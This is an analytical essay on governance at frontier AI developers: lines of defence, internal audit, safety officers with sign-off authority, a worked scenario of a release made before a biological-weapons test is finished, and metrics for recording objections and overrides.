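For example, somebody might steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The research managers decide who may copy the weights, so they are responsible for that risk. A risk team writes the rules on copying and questions any exceptions. Some months later, an internal auditor picks 20 copies at random, checks whether each was authorized, and tells the board how well the managers and the risk team did their jobs.

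A safety lead belongs in the risk team, with the head of research remaining responsible for the dangers of the research. This is one way to limit the carelessness that appointing a safety lead might encourage elsewhere in the company. The EU Code divides responsibility in much the same way and adds oversight by the board.

Schuett expects the model to help the board supervise management and to reveal gaps, such as a risk that two teams each believe the other is handling. Both benefits are plausible, but there is little evidence that the model prevents disasters, and some banks that used it have had serious ones. Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto, in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (2015), blamed such failures on badly designed incentives for risk-takers, monitors who lacked independence or skill, and poor risk assessment by auditors. A developer that adopted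 the full model could still make all of these mistakes.

Schuett makes a fuller case for the auditors in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). Internal auditors are employees, but they report to the board rather than management. Schuett argues that AI developers need them because dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, and because developers don't seem to follow established practice in managing risk. The auditors could find safeguards that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture and take reports from whistleblowers.

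An internal auditor would fill a gap at Anthropic, whose yearly outside review checks whether the company followed its main procedures. The auditor could go further and have someone rerun a test, this time letting the model reason step by step, to see whether the original result holds up.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows things down, that management can capture it, and that its value depends on the auditors' ability to spot what isn't working. The last problem seems the most serious at an AI developer. An auditor in a bank can compare a loan with decades of records on similar loans, but nobody has decades of records on whether a test for dangerous capabilities predicts harm.

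### What experts thought in 2023

Schuett and six colleagues surveyed experts for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). They invited 92 people from AI developers, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. They asked about 50 measures that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence might take, including appointing a chief risk officer, setting up a board risk committee and having an internal audit function.

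On average, the respondents agreed with all 50 measures. For a typical measure, 85% somewhat or strongly agreed and about 5% disagreed. Support was highest, at 98%, for several measures, including testing models for dangerous capabilities before release and having outsiders audit them. People who worked at AI developers were more supportive overall than academics or people from civil society.

So a senior risk officer was not a fringe idea, even inside the companies. But respondents could agree with all 50 ideas, and didn't have to choose between, for example, a chief risk officer and 20 more safety researchers. The survey also doesn't show that a risk officer reduces risk, because it collected opinions about what companies should do. The people who replied may have been keener on such measures than the 41 who didn't.

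### Cost, speed and scarce expertise

Cost is the weakest objection for the largest developers. A risk and audit staff of 20 people, at $1 million each, would cost $20 million a year. That is about 4% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold for California's main rules, but only 0.05% for one with revenue of $40 billion. The EU Code lets small and medium-sized companies give some of these responsibilities to one person, which seems sensible, though that person will have less time to challenge decisions.

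A better objection is that a veto slows the developer down. A developer that waits while its rivals don't may lose customers and influence over how the technology develops. Anthropic gave a version of this argument for dropping its commitment to pause. GovAI's analysts largely accepted it, but said a company that believes this should push harder for regulation that binds everyone. A narrow veto causes less delay than a broad one. Checking that six required tests are complete might take an officer an hour, while a general right to question any research decision could delay work every week.

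The shortage of experts may be the hardest problem. Someone who can judge a biological weapons test could also be designing safeguards, and may be more useful doing that. Hiring outsiders helps only if there are enough of them. According to GovAI, Anthropic argued in early 2026 that broader outside review wasn't feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. But Daniel Didech, the Illinois legislator who sponsored the state's bill, told reporters that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the audits, according to the radio station Rewind 93.5.

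They may both be right, because they had different work in mind. An accounting firm can check whether a company followed the procedures it promised, but it would probably have to hire new people to judge whether a risk assessment is any good. DLA Piper (2026) notes that Illinois requires auditors to be independent, have appropriate experience and get access to all the materials they need. A draft federal bill would have the government license organisations to do these audits, which might help outsiders tell good auditors from bad ones.

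### A release with an unfinished test

Suppose an AI developer with annual revenue of $40 billion plans to release a model on 15 September. Its safety framework requires it to first finish testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Outside biologists have graded 60% of the model's answers and found nothing alarming, but they need three more weeks to grade the rest.

If the company waits until 6 October, $200 million of sales will move into the next quarter and it will miss the revenue target it gave investors. Most of those sales will still happen, but the company will lose perhaps $60 million of them for good because some customers will sign with a rival.

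Whether waiting is worth $60 million depends on how likely an early release is to cause a disaster that the finished test would have prevented:

expected harm = chance of a preventable disaster × cost of the disaster

Before the test is finished, sensible people could put the chance of disaster at either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, the expected harm is $100 million at the first estimate, and the company should wait. At the second estimate it is $10 million, and on these figures the company should go ahead.

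They could also disagree about whose losses to count. If the company can pay at most $20 billion in damages, a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing more damage than that costs it an expected $20 million. It would then gain by releasing the model early, even though the public would be better off if it waited.

**An adviser under the head of research.** In this design, the safety lead reports to the head of research and can only give advice. If the testers mention that the grading is late, the lead finds out on 7 September and recommends waiting. The head of research, who has been promising this model for months, asks whether the results so far show any danger. They don't, so the lead's case for waiting depends on results that nobody has yet. The head of research tells the chief executive that testing is substantially complete, and the company releases the model on time.

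In this case, nobody has overruled a formal objection, and the directors may never learn of the disagreement. The lead could point out that the company is about to break its own framework, which is illegal in California, but a fine of $1 million per violation is a weak deterrent when waiting costs $60 million. The lead might persuade the company more easily by citing European law, because the EU's maximum fine for this company would be $1.2 billion, although the AI Office would first have to find that the early release breached the EU AI Act.

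This design can still produce the right decision if the chief executive is cautious, as Anthropic's was with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it offers little protection if the chief executive mainly cares about quarterly results.

**An officer with sign-off authority.** Suppose no major release can go ahead without the officer's written approval, and only the board can dismiss the officer or cut their pay. The chief executive can override a refusal, but must first send written reasons to the board's risk committee. Sharma recommends a similar rule so that a chief executive can't go ahead first and explain later.

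The officer sees that a required test for biological weapons risks is incomplete and withholds approval. They don't have to show that the model is dangerous. The chief executive must either wait or sign a note admitting that the company released the model before finishing the test. Few would want to sign that, so the company probably delays the release.

The company could get around this in several ways. The head of research could call the release a limited preview for 500 customers, so that it no longer counts as major. The company could also cut the test down by sending the biologists home and having another AI model grade the remaining answers in an afternoon, which would complete every item on the officer's list. An officer who only checks the list will then sign, though one who knows the subject might refuse.

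The chief executive could also write a plausible reason for an override, for example that a rival released a similar model last week, so this one seems to add little danger. Directors who approved the revenue target may be glad to accept that argument. The company would then have a record of a careful process that led to the same early release.

An officer this secure can also do harm by being too cautious. If they hold back five releases in a year and testing finds no problems each time, colleagues may start consulting them as late as possible. The board may not know enough to tell an officer with high standards from one with poor judgement. The company's own staff may also be using the model throughout the three weeks.

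A company's finances affect how long an ethics officer's refusal to approve a launch can last. Sharma suggests that before a board approves a launch, the chief financial officer should work out what a 90-day delay would do to cash, customer contracts and pay. A company that has done this already knows whether it can afford a three-week delay. Otherwise the directors hear about the refusal and the bad financial news on the same day, and they may blame the ethics officer for both.

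Internal auditors would probably come too late to affect this release. But if they later found that the company had replaced the biologists with an AI model, they could tell the board, which might make it harder for the company to scale back the next test.

The evidence for the steps in this stronger design is uneven, and none of the studies behind it covers AI developers.

| Step | Support | Basis |
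|---|---|---|
| The officer hears that the test is late | Some evidence | Companies that received more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits |
| The release waits for approval | Some evidence | Insiders made less from trades that the general counsel had to approve |
| Only the board can dismiss the officer | Mostly judgement | The bank studies measured rank and pay, not protection from dismissal |
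| The chief executive must record an override | Judgement | NASA recorded one in 2006, but a single case can't show an effect |
| A board committee reviews the override | Mixed evidence | Banks did better in the crisis if the risk officer reported to the board, but requiring a risk committee had no clear effect |
| The company has planned for a delay | Judgement | Nobody seems to have tested this |

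Requiring approval is the best-supported step, and a company can introduce it without reorganising anything. But its effect was seen with share trades, and expecting the same effect when $200 million of sales depends on the decision is a judgement that goes beyond the evidence.

### Why a dozen companies are too few

It would be better to compare companies that use the stronger design with companies that use the weaker one. GovAI counted 12 companies with safety frameworks in March 2026. Suppose six use the stronger design and six use the weaker one, and that the stronger design cuts the chance of a serious incident in a given year from 40% to 20%.

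On average, 2.4 of the companies with weak officers would have an incident, compared with 1.2 of the others. With numbers this small, chance strongly affects the result. Researchers usually want a difference so large that it would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. A one-year comparison would meet that standard only about 6% of the time, even though the officers in this example are very effective. Researchers would need more than 60 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of meeting it.

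Following the same 12 companies for ten years would provide too little evidence, even though 120 yearly observations is close to the number needed. A company that is careless in one year will probably be careless in the next, so researchers would learn much less from ten years at one company than from one year at ten companies. The roles would also change in that time, if OpenAI's reorganisations are any guide, and the models released in the tenth year will be far more capable than those in the first.

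Researchers would also struggle to sort the companies into groups, and might disagree about where each belongs. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a form of sign-off authority but holds another senior research job. OpenAI's head of safety has no veto, but a board-level committee at the company can halt a release.

### What a company could record

A single company can learn more by studying its own decisions. It should start with overrides, but the number means little by itself. An officer with no overrides may be very persuasive or may never object to anything. The company therefore also needs to count objections:

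share of objections that worked = objections that changed the decision ÷ all objections

Suppose an officer reviews 40 decisions in a year and objects to eight. The company changes its plans after five of the objections and overrides the other three. The officer appears to have real influence, since 63% of the objections led to changes. If another officer reviews 40 decisions and objects to none, this percentage can't be calculated, and the board should ask why the officer never objected.

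An officer can inflate this figure by objecting only when they expect to win. The reasons for overrides are harder to manipulate, particularly if someone reads them together at the end of the year. Three notes that each mention a competitor's launch would suggest an unwritten policy. After an override, the company could still finish the disputed test and record whether the result would have changed the decision. Over several years, these records would show whether the officer or the chief executive had better judgement, and would protect the company from an officer who is usually wrong.

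The company should record delays in a similar way. A model can be late for reasons unrelated to the officer, such as a data centre failure, so somebody has to write down the reason at the time, when people are less likely to misremember it. The company should also record what people did during the delay. If it waited three weeks and then released the same model with the same evidence and safeguards, the officer delayed the release without making it any safer.

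Signatories to the EU Code already have some reason to keep these records. They must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments so that they can show them to the AI Office on request, and overrides seem to count as key decisions.

An anonymous survey can help the company tell whether a rise in staff reports means more problems or more trust in the channel. The EU Code treats such surveys as one possible sign of a healthy risk culture, if they find that staff know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so. A company could also ask whether staff had seen a safety problem in the past year:

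share reported = staff who reported a problem ÷ staff who saw one

Suppose a company surveys 400 engineers and finds that 40 saw a problem, of whom four, or 10%, reported one. A year later, 30 have seen a problem and 12 of them, or 40%, have reported one. Reports have tripled, but this is good news because fewer engineers are seeing problems and a larger share of those who do are reporting them. The survey has to be anonymous enough for people to answer honestly, and its counts may overstate the number of problems because several engineers may have seen the same one. The company would also need to track how many concerns led to a fix.

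All of these figures come from the company, which has an interest in how they look. GovAI similarly complained that Anthropic's public reports largely leave the company "grading its own homework". Government reports won't solve this soon. California must report annually on safety incidents and whistleblowers from 2027, and New York must report on incidents from 2028, but both will publish combined figures that don't identify companies.

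Outside auditors with access to the record of objections and overrides could choose ten releases themselves, compare the officer's original advice with what the board heard, and interview the people who ran the tests. Illinois will require a compliance audit, which could include some of these checks where the company's framework gives the officer a role. The audit may not show whether the officer's objections were sound.

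A board that doesn't want to wait until 2028 could run a drill. With the directors' permission, an auditor could put a deliberately incomplete test result in the papers for a minor release and see whether anyone stops the release, much as Soltes checked hotlines by sending them inquiries. The auditor would have to step in before the model went out. If the officer approves the release, the board has learned something it couldn't have learned from a policy document. But a tired officer might miss a bad result they would normally catch, so the board should repeat the drill before drawing conclusions about the officer.
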